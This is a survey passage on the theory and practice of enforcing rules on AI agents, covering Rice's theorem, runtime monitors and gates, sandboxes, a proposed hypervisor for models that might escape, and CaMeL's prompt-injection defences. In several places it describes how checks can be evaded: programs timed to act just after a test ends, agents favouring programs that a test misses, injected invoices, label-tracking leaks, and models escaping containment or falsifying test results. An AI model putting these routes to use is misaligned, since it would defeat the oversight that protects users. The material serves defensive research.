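Any breach of the prohibition can be certified, but compliance can't always be. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is the certificate, and anyone can check it by running the program that far. For any program *M*, we can write a second program that runs *M* and opens the safe if *M* stops. The second program is safe only if *M* never stops. A rulebook that certified every safe program would therefore also identify every program that runs forever, which no procedure can do.

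The duty fails on both sides, because either answer can depend on *M* never stopping:

- One plan responds to its *n*th request by running *M* for *n* steps, and it answers only if *M* has not stopped by then. If *M* stops at step 1,000, the plan ignores the 1,000th request and every later one. It keeps the rule only if *M* runs forever.
- Another plan runs *M* to the end before answering anything. It breaks the rule only if *M* runs forever.

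There is also no machine that can confirm every case of compliance with secrecy, or every breach. A plan that publishes its secret once *M* stops is compliant only if *M* runs forever. Another plan might publish "0" immediately if its secret is 0, but wait until *M* stops to publish "0" if its secret is 1. The two reports match if *M* stops, but if *M* runs forever, the second report stays empty and the difference reveals the secret. While the second report is empty, a machine comparing the two runs can't tell whether it will stay empty.

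This result about secrecy depends on Pérez-Acle's assumption that outsiders see what a program publishes but not when. Lampson's covert channels included timing. If delays count as leaks, the two runs in a breach differ at some definite step, so a machine can confirm the breach, but it still cannot confirm every case of compliance.

Pérez-Acle then proves that, for any rule about visible behaviour, a rulebook can certify every program in a category exactly when two conditions hold. A finite record of events must be enough to show that a program belongs to the category, whatever it does later, and a machine must be able to list the records that count. The category of programs that open the safe qualifies, but the category of programs that never open it doesn't. A rule therefore can't have complete rulebooks for both the programs it permits and those it forbids, unless it permits everything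 or forbids everything. A program that never visibly does anything must count as either permitted or forbidden, and the rulebook for that side can't be complete, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule-writers who want certifiable compliance to require something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts. Compliance with such rules is easy to confirm, but the rules are often inadequate, since a script could publish the attestation and then empty the account.

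### The program that every sound rulebook omits

No sound rulebook can certify every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows how to use a rulebook to construct a safe program that it cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept as proof of the program's own safety. If it finds one, it opens the safe; otherwise it keeps searching.

If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe. The rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program, so it would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies the program, which keeps searching forever and never opens the safe. This makes the program safe, even though the rulebook does not certify it. Adding the program to the rulebook as a special case produces a new rulebook that fails to certify a different safe program.

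The program that a sound checker omits is not much longer than the checker itself. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple sound checkers, which were between 64 and 409 characters long. Each program was longer than its checker by fewer than 950 characters of wrapping.

Leaving this program out loses nothing useful, since it never does anything. Other omissions could matter more, and the omitted programs need not refer to the rulebook. Pérez-Acle describes a plan that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and nobody had proved it when Pérez-Acle wrote. The plan passed tests of up to a million steps, but certifying it as safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

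### What a time limit changes

If a program may run for only *T* steps, a pre-check can always find out whether it will open the safe by running a copy in a sandbox for *T* steps. The same approach works for secrecy, by comparing two runs, and for answering a fixed number of requests. This leaves open whether a pre-check could get the answer sooner by studying the code.

No pre-check can correctly judge every program in much less time than the program is allowed to run. A program can run the pre-check on its own code, then open the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". The verdict is therefore wrong unless the pre-check takes so long that the program runs out of time before it can act. Pérez-Acle concludes that a pre-check that is always right must, in the worst case, do as much work as running the program for its full time, to within a constant factor.

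Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and generated an opponent of this kind for each. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven were wrong about their own opponents at every limit. Those seven checkers included one that simulated half the run, one that looked for the forbidden instruction in the code, and one that flipped a coin.

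The same reasoning shows why the finite memory of real computers helps little. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, so a program that has run for that many steps without opening the safe must have repeated a state and will never open it. But 300 bits give about 10^90 states, and the worst-case computation needed for an always-correct check grows in proportion to the number of states.

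A time limit also weakens the rule from "never opens the safe" to "does not open the safe within an hour". The difference matters when the system is meant to keep running after the check, but not if the layer stops the real program after an hour and the program can't leave another one behind to run later.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a case of this kind, in which an agent proposes changes to itself and an automated check accepts only improvements. For the case where running time is unlimited, they construct an update that is good if the check rejects it and bad if the check accepts it. Letting the check use randomness doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. When the test and the number of proposals are both limited, a check can reliably find an update that improves the test score whenever one exists. But they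 also construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

### Random programs and hostile programs

These theorems concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs cause trouble, using 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, with 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The pre-check ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the safe was still shut.

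Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program of length 4 but passed 30.2% of those of length 24. At that length, a 16-step test passed 2.9% and a 32-step test passed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

For the secrecy rule, longer tests also eliminated the misses, but not the false blocks. Tests of every length wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle examined the compliant programs that the 1,024-step and 4,096-step tests had refused. Each published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

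The results for the prohibition suggest that a 128-step test is good enough for programs that nobody designed to get past it. A random program rarely counts for a long time and then does something forbidden, but it is easy to write one that does. On Pérez-Acle's simulated computer, a program that counts down from *d* before opening the safe opens it at step 2*d* + 3. Counting down from 63 delays the act until step 129, just after the test ends. Counting down from 500,000 gets the program past a million-step test and makes it longer only by the extra digits in the number.

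The 1.6% and 30.2% rates therefore apply to one way of generating random programs. Pérez-Acle notes that a different mix would give different rates and that the figures do not describe deployed agents. An agent writes programs to achieve something, so they are not random. If the agent gains from getting a forbidden program accepted and can learn how the test works, its search may favour the rare programs that the test misses. The error rate on random programs would then be a poor predictor of the error rate in use.

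### Lists between the obligatory and the forbidden

A pre-check does not have to sort every program correctly to be useful. Pérez-Acle separates what it must admit from what it may admit. Let *P* be all the programs that the rules permit, and let *O* be the smaller set that the pre-check is obliged to let through because users need them. The pre-check then needs a list *A* such that

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

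which means that *A* contains everything in *O* and nothing outside *P*. It doesn't matter which of the other permitted programs are on it. A pre-check that always reaches a verdict can meet both demands if, and only if, there is such an *A* whose members a machine can recognise.

If *O* is the same as *P*, the pre-check again needs an exact answer, and it fails for Pérez-Acle's three rules. If *O* is narrow, the check can be trivial. Pérez-Acle's example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which are all harmless and which a machine can recognise by their form. For the bill-paying script, *O* might consist of scripts that contain a fixed list of payments, each to an approved account, with no loops and a total of no more than £500. A machine could check all of that from the text, and such scripts would be enough for many users.

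Several widely used systems work this way or change the question to one that can be answered. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. A verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. The verifier is part of the trusted base, and in 2020 a mistake in how it tracked the possible values of numbers let programs read and write kernel memory they should not have been able to access.

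Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, instead gives each transaction a computation budget, measured in units called gas. Every operation uses some gas, and the transaction fails if the gas runs out. This ensures that every program stops, but not that its actions before then are acceptable.

With proof-carrying code, a program must come with a proof that it is safe, and the pre-check only verifies the proof. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. The method suits a capable but untrusted AI system, because the system can find the proof and the result does not depend on its honesty. The pre-check still rejects safe programs that have no proof.

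How many safe programs a list refuses depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a simple type with three, four or five internal states, then tried the simplest list for each rule. For the prohibition, the list admitted only machines with no forbidden instruction anywhere. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it refused 28.1% of the safe ones with three states and 52.7% of those with five. For secrecy, the list admitted only machines that publish nothing, and the share of compliant machines it refused rose from 64.7% to 89.1%. For the duty, a list of machines without loops made no errors. Machines this small can be classified exactly, so the refusals were due to the crudeness of the lists rather than a limit on what can be computed.

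Better methods refuse fewer programs. On all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, Pérez-Acle's more careful methods reached a verdict on 98.2% for the prohibition and were never wrong. For secrecy, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status was known. People can also adapt their programs to the list. A programmer whose eBPF program fails the verifier can rewrite it until it passes, and an agent could do the same with a refused script. The proportion of safe programs that a list refuses may therefore overstate how much useful work it prevents.

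### Whether Rice's theorem dooms the governance of behaviour

Several works draw broader conclusions from Rice's theorem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends it to agents that interact with their surroundings, and shows that no procedure can decide every question about their behaviour either. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to automated content moderation, code review and the verification of aligned AI, and concludes that these can never offer complete guarantees. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) goes furthest, arguing that behavioural governance of AI agents "fails structurally".

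McCann defines behavioural governance as a procedure that returns "allow" for every program whose behaviour has the required property and "deny" for every other program. By Rice's theorem, no such procedure exists. But this definition requires an exact check of any program before it runs, and few of the measures McCann later criticises attempt that.

Program analysers come closest to deciding in advance whether a program is safe. McCann is right that none can decide for every program whether it will break a rule, but this is a failure only if the analyser must always answer correctly. McCann writes that any approximation must miss some violations, flag some innocent behaviour, or do both. The eBPF verifier is designed to err only by rejecting safe programs. Whether that counts as failure depends on how many useful programs it rejects, which Rice's theorem doesn't determine.

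The argument is weaker for monitors that watch an agent as it runs. McCann says no monitor can determine in general whether a program's next action will break a rule. This is true of a monitor that has to predict the action, but not of one that waits for the agent to attempt a transfer and then applies the cap.

The argument from Rice's theorem is weaker still for content filters. The theorem concerns everything a program might ever do, whereas a filter examines one finite piece of text, and a machine can decide whether that text contains a given word. McCann acknowledges that filters avoid the theorem by checking outputs one at a time, and objects instead that nobody can formally specify "harmful" or "private" for ordinary language. That may be true, but the difficulty comes from the open texture of language, not from Rice's theorem. Filters also face some proven limits, which come from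 cryptography. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the text is a program that someone will run, because the filter is then judging in advance what that program will do.

McCann proposes judging a program's requests instead of the program itself. Programs could run any computation but could not act on the world directly. They would have to submit each action as a structured request, which a single boundary would allow or deny. Checking whether a particular transfer exceeds the cap is much easier than determining whether a script will ever overspend. McCann notes that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding to work this way.

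## Rules a gate can enforce action by action

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles refund requests for a financial company. Always staying within a refund limit is a property of a program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do so. But a counter outside the program can easily enforce a limit on total refunds by adding up the refunds so far and blocking any that would take the total over the limit.

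The spending limit holds for the program and the counter together, even if nobody ever finds out whether the program would have overspent on its own. The counter doesn't have to predict that, so intervening can succeed where prediction fails. It can also take little computing time. In McCann's simulation, the agent proposed 847 actions in response to 200 refund requests. The gate allowed 423, refused 312 that broke a rule and referred 112 to a person. Checking an action against 20 rules typically took about a microsecond.

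Some rules can't be enforced this way, however fast the gate is.

### Watching and stopping

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only prohibitions.

A monitor can enforce only prohibitions, for three reasons. First, it observes a single run of the program, so the rule must apply to each run by itself. This excludes secrecy rules, which compare runs. Second, the monitor has no information about the future, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a run become unacceptable and rely on a later step to correct it. This excludes duties. Third, the monitor has to act at some definite step, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite time.

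In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program at any attempt to send. In another example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller may stop.

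Even some prohibitions are impossible for a monitor to enforce. The rule "Never keep a user waiting more than ten seconds for a resource" is broken at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, but the user still doesn't get the resource.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions as well as stop them. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that report to the program that an action has succeeded, hold it back, and carry it out later if the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way. Such a monitor can enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. It holds the payment until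 the assistant issues the confirmation, then releases both.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for what they call renewal properties, provided that a machine can check whether a finite sequence of actions complies and that doing nothing is acceptable. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run complies exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything done so far is acceptable. All prohibitions and some duties are renewal properties.

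Overlapping duties can fail this test. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always makes the next payment before confirming the last one: pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always outstanding, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release what it holds. Ligatti and colleagues found this pattern in a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens.

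The technique also works only if the monitor can convincingly fake the action. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply and then decide whether the email should have gone out. A payment has the same problem if the assistant needs the bank's receipt before it can write the confirmation.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that run commands on a computer. The system runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It works out what the command did from its calls to the operating system, then either makes the changes permanent or discards them. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and runs the same upload command again. The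 system allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copying passed the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report.

On two benchmarks of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks whose harm lies only in their meaning. It also excludes attacks through systems that Tether doesn't trace, such as databases and background services, although Tether can block access to those systems altogether. Holding back requests also has the limit that Ligatti and colleagues described, because nobody can recall a request once the proxy forwards it.

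### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with pre-checks. A pre-check can enforce a rule, such as "stop within 100 steps", exactly when some procedure can correctly decide whether any given program obeys it. A monitor can enforce nearly all of these rules too, by running the same check when the program loads.

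A monitor can enforce some rules that a pre-check cannot. For example, no pre-check can decide for every program whether it will ever write to the part of a disk that starts the computer, but a monitor can ban such writes by stopping the program when it is about to make one. Pre-checks are still useful in practice because they find a problem before any work begins, whereas a monitor may stop a program halfway and leave someone to undo what the program has done.

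Waiting for a breach also fails when the breach can't be repaired by the time it is detected. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. A program must not announce this if it will use the resource again. A monitor can detect the later use, but by then two programs may have the resource. To stop the false announcement, the monitor would have to predict what the program will do, which again runs into the halting problem. An AI agent's promise not to do something again raises the same difficulty if people act on the promise before anyone can test it.

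A third method, rewriting the program before it runs, can enforce some secrecy rules that no monitor can. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. In general, a monitor can't compare the two cases. A rewriter can change the program so that any list of files it requests omits the secret one. Nobody has to determine whether the program would have reacted to the file. A containment layer can do something similar by withholding a secret from the assistant, but then the assistant can't use the secret for legitimate work either.

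### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray asks what is possible when actions are irreversible, as payments and emails usually are. The gate must decide on each action before it takes effect, and it can't hold one back to see what follows. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule exactly if and only if the rule is a prohibition and the gate can recognise which histories are still acceptable. (The result assumes that at least one course of action complies with the rule.)

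If a rule is a prohibition and a recogniser for acceptable histories exists, a gate can enforce the rule by running the recogniser on the actions that have already taken effect. When the assistant proposes another action, the gate checks whether the history would still be acceptable with it added. If it would not, the gate blocks the action and leaves the recogniser's state unchanged. The history therefore never contains a breach, so the gate is sound. If the assistant's proposals comply with the rule, every opening part of the sequence is acceptable and the gate never interferes.

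For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces some rule exactly but the rule is not a prohibition. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks the rule even though every finite opening part of it could be continued in a way that complies. Ray has the assistant propose this sequence one action at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the new one, are also the start of some compliant sequence, so a gate that never interferes with compliant behaviour must allow the new action. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, which breaks the rule, contradicting the assumption that it enforces the rule exactly.

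Finally, the gate can recognise the acceptable histories, because a finite history is acceptable exactly when the gate would have allowed every action in it.

For example, a rule might require a confirmation after every payment. The gate has to allow the payment, because "pay, confirm" complies. If the assistant then does nothing, it breaks the rule and the gate has no action left to block. Blocking the payment would prevent this, but it would also stop an assistant that was going to confirm. Ray shows that letting the gate choose at random or substitute a different action doesn't help.

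A designer can still get much of the benefit from a different rule. After a payment, the gate could block everything except the confirmation, as Schneider's monitor does with the seller, so that at most one payment is left unconfirmed. Alternatively, the layer could send the confirmation itself, which moves the duty from the assistant to the layer's code.

### The cap and the revocation rule at work

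Two of the three rules from Ray's email and payments assistant fit this method well. The revocation rule needs a machine with two states, "active" and "revoked". It starts in "active", switches permanently to "revoked" when the user presses the revoke button, and from then on refuses every attempt to send emails or money.

The state of the cap's machine is a running total for each recipient and day. Every total starts at zero, and the cap is again £500. With both machines running, an action goes ahead only if both accept it.

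| Step | Event | Cap machine | Revocation machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: pay roofer £300 | 0 + 300 = 300, accepts | Active, accepts | Allowed |
| 2 | Monday: pay roofer £250 | 300 + 250 = 550, refuses | Active, accepts | Blocked; total stays at 300 |
| 3 | Monday: pay landlord £250 | 0 + 250 = 250, accepts | Active, accepts | Allowed |
| 4 | Monday: pay roofer £200 | 300 + 200 = 500, accepts | Active, accepts | Allowed |
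| 5 | Tuesday: pay roofer £50 | 0 + 50 = 50, accepts | Active, accepts | Allowed |
| 6 | Tuesday: user revokes access | No change | Switches to revoked | – |
| 7 | Tuesday: email landlord | Not a transfer, accepts | Revoked, refuses | Blocked |
| 8 | Tuesday: pay roofer £10 | 50 + 10 = 60, accepts | Revoked, refuses | Blocked; total stays at 50 |

The totals must include only transfers that take effect. If the cap's machine added the £250 at step 2 to its total before blocking that transfer, it would wrongly block the £200 transfer at step 4. At step 8, it has to wait for the other machine's result before changing its total.

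After the refusal at step 2, the assistant tried a smaller amount. Even if it had tried £1 two hundred times, or split the money in any other way, the roofer's total for Monday would not have passed £500. Ray's proof covers every sequence of proposals, including those that respond to earlier refusals. An assistant therefore cannot exceed the cap by searching harder, although it may find harmful actions that the cap allows.

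A gate can block actions without making an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports tests of small, fixed checks on the details of each action and the contents of a database. On the benchmark used, agents completed more tasks with the checks, because some of the blocked actions would have corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish.

### Where the personal-data rule breaks the method

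The rule against emailing personal data to strangers is also a prohibition, and it looks even simpler than the cap because the gate needs no memory. The gate blocks an email if the message contains personal data and the recipient is not on the approved list.

Ray's theorem proves what a gate can enforce if an outside source correctly supplies a fixed set of facts, including such answers. The approved list can supply the first answer, but a judge has to supply the second, as with the sentence about the tenant's chemotherapy. The gate's logic doesn't catch the judge's mistakes, and Ray's separate results on judges give error rates instead of an exact guarantee.

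A gate can avoid the need for the judge by enforcing a stricter rule that a machine can check, such as the blanket ban on emailing strangers. A more refined rule tracks where data came from, as Tether does with its labels. The user could mark the address book and medical letters as sensitive, and the gate could then block email to strangers once the assistant had read either.

This rule tests where information came from instead of what it means, and the two tests can give different results. After looking up a friend's address, the assistant could no longer write to a restaurant about a table. But if the user mentioned the tenant's treatment in conversation, no label would be attached, so the assistant could pass the news to anyone. The rule is exact for what it covers, but whether it is adequate depends on how well the labels match what people consider personal.

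### Analysing the rules themselves

Before relying on a set of rules, its writer might want to check whether the rules can ever block anything. A rule that can't is probably a mistake, like the empty safety rules that Moon and Varshney's checks missed. Ray proves that in one rich rule language, no procedure can determine, for every set of rules, whether it can ever block anything.

The language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. A simple machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, so no procedure can decide for every such machine whether it halts. Ray turns any such machine into a set of rules. Each time the assistant performs an action called "tick", the rules carry out one instruction of the machine, and they forbid the tick that would make it halt. So the rules can block an action if and only if the machine halts.

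A gate could still enforce these rules perfectly, since it has to carry out only one instruction per tick. The contrast is the same as with the refund limit, except that here the rules are the unpredictable program.

Ray also gives a restricted language in which analysis is always possible. Its counters only go up, and each test compares a single counter with a fixed number. The language can express both the cap and the revocation rule. Each day gets a new counter, so none needs to be reset. Amounts can't be negative, which also rules out the −£200 transfer that would have lowered the running total.

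Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, a total that has passed £500 can never come back down, so all totals above the cap are equivalent. If amounts are in whole pounds, the analyst needs to consider only 502 values: 0 to 500, and "over". Second, recipients are independent. If a sequence of transfers breaks the cap, the transfers to one recipient are enough to break it, so the analyst can study a single recipient instead of an unlimited number. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although the analysis may take a long time.

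Ordinary requests can easily go beyond the language that Ray proved analysable. A user might want a returned payment to reduce the day's total, which requires a counter that goes down. The rule "Never pay the roofer more than the landlord" compares two counters. A language that allows such comparisons can be impossible to analyse even if its counters only go up. Ray's impossibility proof for counters that go down uses two of them, each tested for zero, so it doesn't settle whether a language with only one can be analysed. Rule writers may therefore have to choose between expressing exactly what they want and being able to check their rules.

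Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's rules in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Someone writing rules in Lean can state a general aim, such as never letting secret data reach the agent, and prove that the detailed rules achieve it over runs of any length. Attempting the proof can reveal a loophole that defeats the stated aim, but it can't reveal that the writer forgot to state some other aim.

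### What a perfect gate leaves open

Even a gate that applies its rules without error depends on its input. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and he warned that some might be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, the cap misses money the assistant spends on gift cards through a shopping tool if the layer doesn't count the purchase as a transfer.

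Hamlen and colleagues distinguish failures caused by missing information from those caused by a lack of computing power. A more powerful enforcement mechanism may help when the gate has the relevant facts but can't compute what follows from them. No mechanism will help if the events the gate observes don't include those facts.

Designers can give a gate more facts to check. FORGE, the gate in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), tracks which messages and approvals led to each action, so a rule can require that a manager approved a payment, but FORGE can't establish that the manager was right to approve it. Tether uses the files that a command reads and writes to infer where data moved. When it can't tell, it treats the data as copied, for example when a script reads one file and then writes another. Sistla and colleagues tested this inference on randomly generated sequences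 of file operations but didn't prove it correct, so it remains part of the trusted base.

The choice of rules also remains open. McCann acknowledges that a program can carry out a harmful plan using only actions the rules allow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, finds that most existing systems verify individual actions and that none reliably verifies the safety of whole tasks at scale.

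Records of past decisions can help a company choose a limit. McCann replayed the simulated refund requests with the limit raised from $500 to $1,000 and found that 89 of the 312 refused actions would have gone through. The gate can enforce either limit, so the company has to decide which one it wants. The replay doesn't show how the agent would have behaved under the higher limit, since an agent whose refund goes through may do something different next.

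## Isolating the model and proving the layer correct

A gate can cap the assistant's payments only if the assistant has no other way to pay. If it can write a script that contacts the bank directly, the gate never receives those transfers and its running totals are wrong. Isolation closes such routes, and formal verification can then prove that the code on the remaining route follows its rules, whatever requests the assistant sends.

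### Sandboxes and virtual machines

Programs reach files, networks and each other by making requests to the operating system. Before any risky code runs, a process sandbox sets the operating system to refuse most of these requests. The program still shares that operating system with everything else on the machine, so a bug in the operating system's kernel can let it out. A virtual machine puts the boundary below the operating system. It gives the program what looks like a separate computer with its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart. A program that takes over its own operating system is still confined to its virtual machine, unless the hypervisor also has a bug.

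In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues add three more methods. Some programming languages prevent a program from introducing new code. An emulator carries out a program's instructions in software, which is slow. An air gap physically disconnects the machine from any network. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining methods of different kinds, so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole container.

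They gave this advice because every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked up in a public database of security flaws had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that were easy for a human to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand something smarter than a human. Moon and Varshney point to a more recent example, Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program gain privileges it should not have. It came to light in April 2026, after going unnoticed for nearly a decade.

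An air gap keeps the system off the internet, but it does not stop the system from falsifying its test results, disabling the monitoring or altering the hardware. Graphics processors are another difficulty, because AI models need them and their drivers combine complicated code with low-level access to the hardware. Babcock and colleagues were not sure how best to handle this problem.

The guidelines sort containment into three levels according to how much inconvenience developers would accept. Light containment means tools such as firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as using specialised hardware or stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment requires a strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing could get round it. One example is limiting the system to a few yes-or-no answers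 and shuffling them before anyone reads them. The guidelines predict that developers in a competitive field will avoid heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. The sandboxes that Moon and Varshney list for today's agents, such as Docker and Firecracker, belong to the light level.

Even a flawless sandbox would leave most of the rules unenforced, because it controls only access to files, memory and network connections. If the assistant may connect to the bank, the sandbox allows a £5,000 transfer just as it allows a £50 one. But it can force the assistant to make transfers through a gate that checks amounts.

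### A hypervisor for hostile models

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose Guillotine, a hypervisor designed for models that might try to escape. An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it supervises, so a program can sometimes work out what the hypervisor has been doing from the state of the processor's caches. Guillotine therefore runs the model and the hypervisor on separate cores, and the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory.

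To use a device such as a network card, the model writes a request in a shared area of memory and sends a signal. A hypervisor core inspects the request and operates the device itself. The hypervisor can also pause the model, read its memory and prevent it from creating new executable code, which is meant to stop the model from rewriting itself.

The design has six levels of isolation:

- **Standard:** the model works normally, within the hypervisor's restrictions.
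- **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
- **Severed:** the model loses all its connections but stays switched on, so that people can examine it.
- **Offline:** everything powers down, and the cables are unplugged.
- **Decapitation:** the cables are damaged, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
- **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines.

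Seven administrators control these levels. Any three can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five, which makes it harder for a model to get out by persuading administrators. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the system goes offline.

Guillotine is a proposal that depends on chips nobody had built. Mickens and colleagues also say that the hypervisor should be formally verified and that governments should require dangerous models to run on it. The largest gap is that they leave open what should count as a reason to cut a model off, though they specify in detail how to do it. A hypervisor core carries out a request "if the request is reasonable", and a detector decides when the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box and include it in the trusted base.

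### Separating instructions from data

Isolation doesn't help when an assistant misuses access it needs for its job. One cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will read. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction to empty the account.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps such text away from the model that makes the decisions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the user writes, "Pay the roofer's latest invoice." A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the roofer's latest email, extract the amount, and pay it to the roofer's saved account. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount. An interpreter stores the result as a variable that the planning model never reads, so the hidden instruction can't add a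 step to the program.

An injection can still change what the existing steps do. For example, it might make the second model return £4,800 instead of £480. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar example where an injection in a calendar can't choose who receives an email but can alter its content. As a defence, CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, a short piece of code checks these labels and allows or denies the call. It could refuse any payment whose amount came from an email.

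CaMeL assumes that the user's request and some of the tools are trustworthy. Its separation protects the plan from outsiders but not from the model that writes it. If the planning model wrote a harmful plan on its own, only the checks on individual calls could block it.

Those checks also can't easily express duties, since each one looks at a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a pre-check that examines the whole plan. It can confirm, for example, that a plan that opens an incident ticket later closes or escalates it. A gate can't enforce such a rule exactly. Although no pre-check can decide the rule for every program, this one only has to handle CaMeL's plans, which use a restricted form of Python without arbitrary loops. It treats each remaining loop as if it could run any number of times, which makes the set of possible states finite but leads it to reject some safe plans.

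Tracking labels correctly is hard, and CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two leaks in it. In simplified form, the first leak uses a variable called "rich" that starts as true. The plan changes it to false only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable doesn't change, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret. The plan can then email an outsider whenever "rich" is true, which reveals that the balance is high. The second leak, of the same kind that Lampson's customer faced in 1973, comes from code that reruns a plan after the checks block it. Whether a plan gets blocked can depend on a secret, and because CaMeL doesn't track the reruns, an attacker can extract the secret one bit at a time.

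The checks also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions for agents to find. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%), about half as many as without them. They also built an alternative on an interpreter whose label tracking they proved sound with a proof checker. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

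Both failures involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could complete such tasks because its plans could declare a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. Removing that ability blocked the attack but also stopped the agent from paying genuine bills from a file. Labels record where an instruction came from, so they couldn't distinguish the genuine bill from the fake one when both came from the same place.

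In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) concludes that a strict secrecy rule is too strong for useful agents, because they are supposed to let outside text influence what they do. Dongol instead compares an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. The first agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the second would not also leak. One way to achieve this is to permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could exploit as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proved that this works for every plan, under certain assumptions about when and how the model obeys an injection. However, the payments assistant could then no longer pay a bill after reading the email that contained it.

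Separation therefore prevents many attacks, but rules about what the agent may do are still necessary. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) similarly concludes that separating instructions from data would stop a large share of prompt injections but probably not all of them.

### A proof that covers any action

Containment verification, Moon and Varshney's method, makes no assumptions about the model's intentions. The proof treats the model as an empty procedure that can return any action. It has to show that the software turning actions into effects obeys the policy for every action. A more capable model can choose its actions more cleverly, but the proof already covers every action it could choose.

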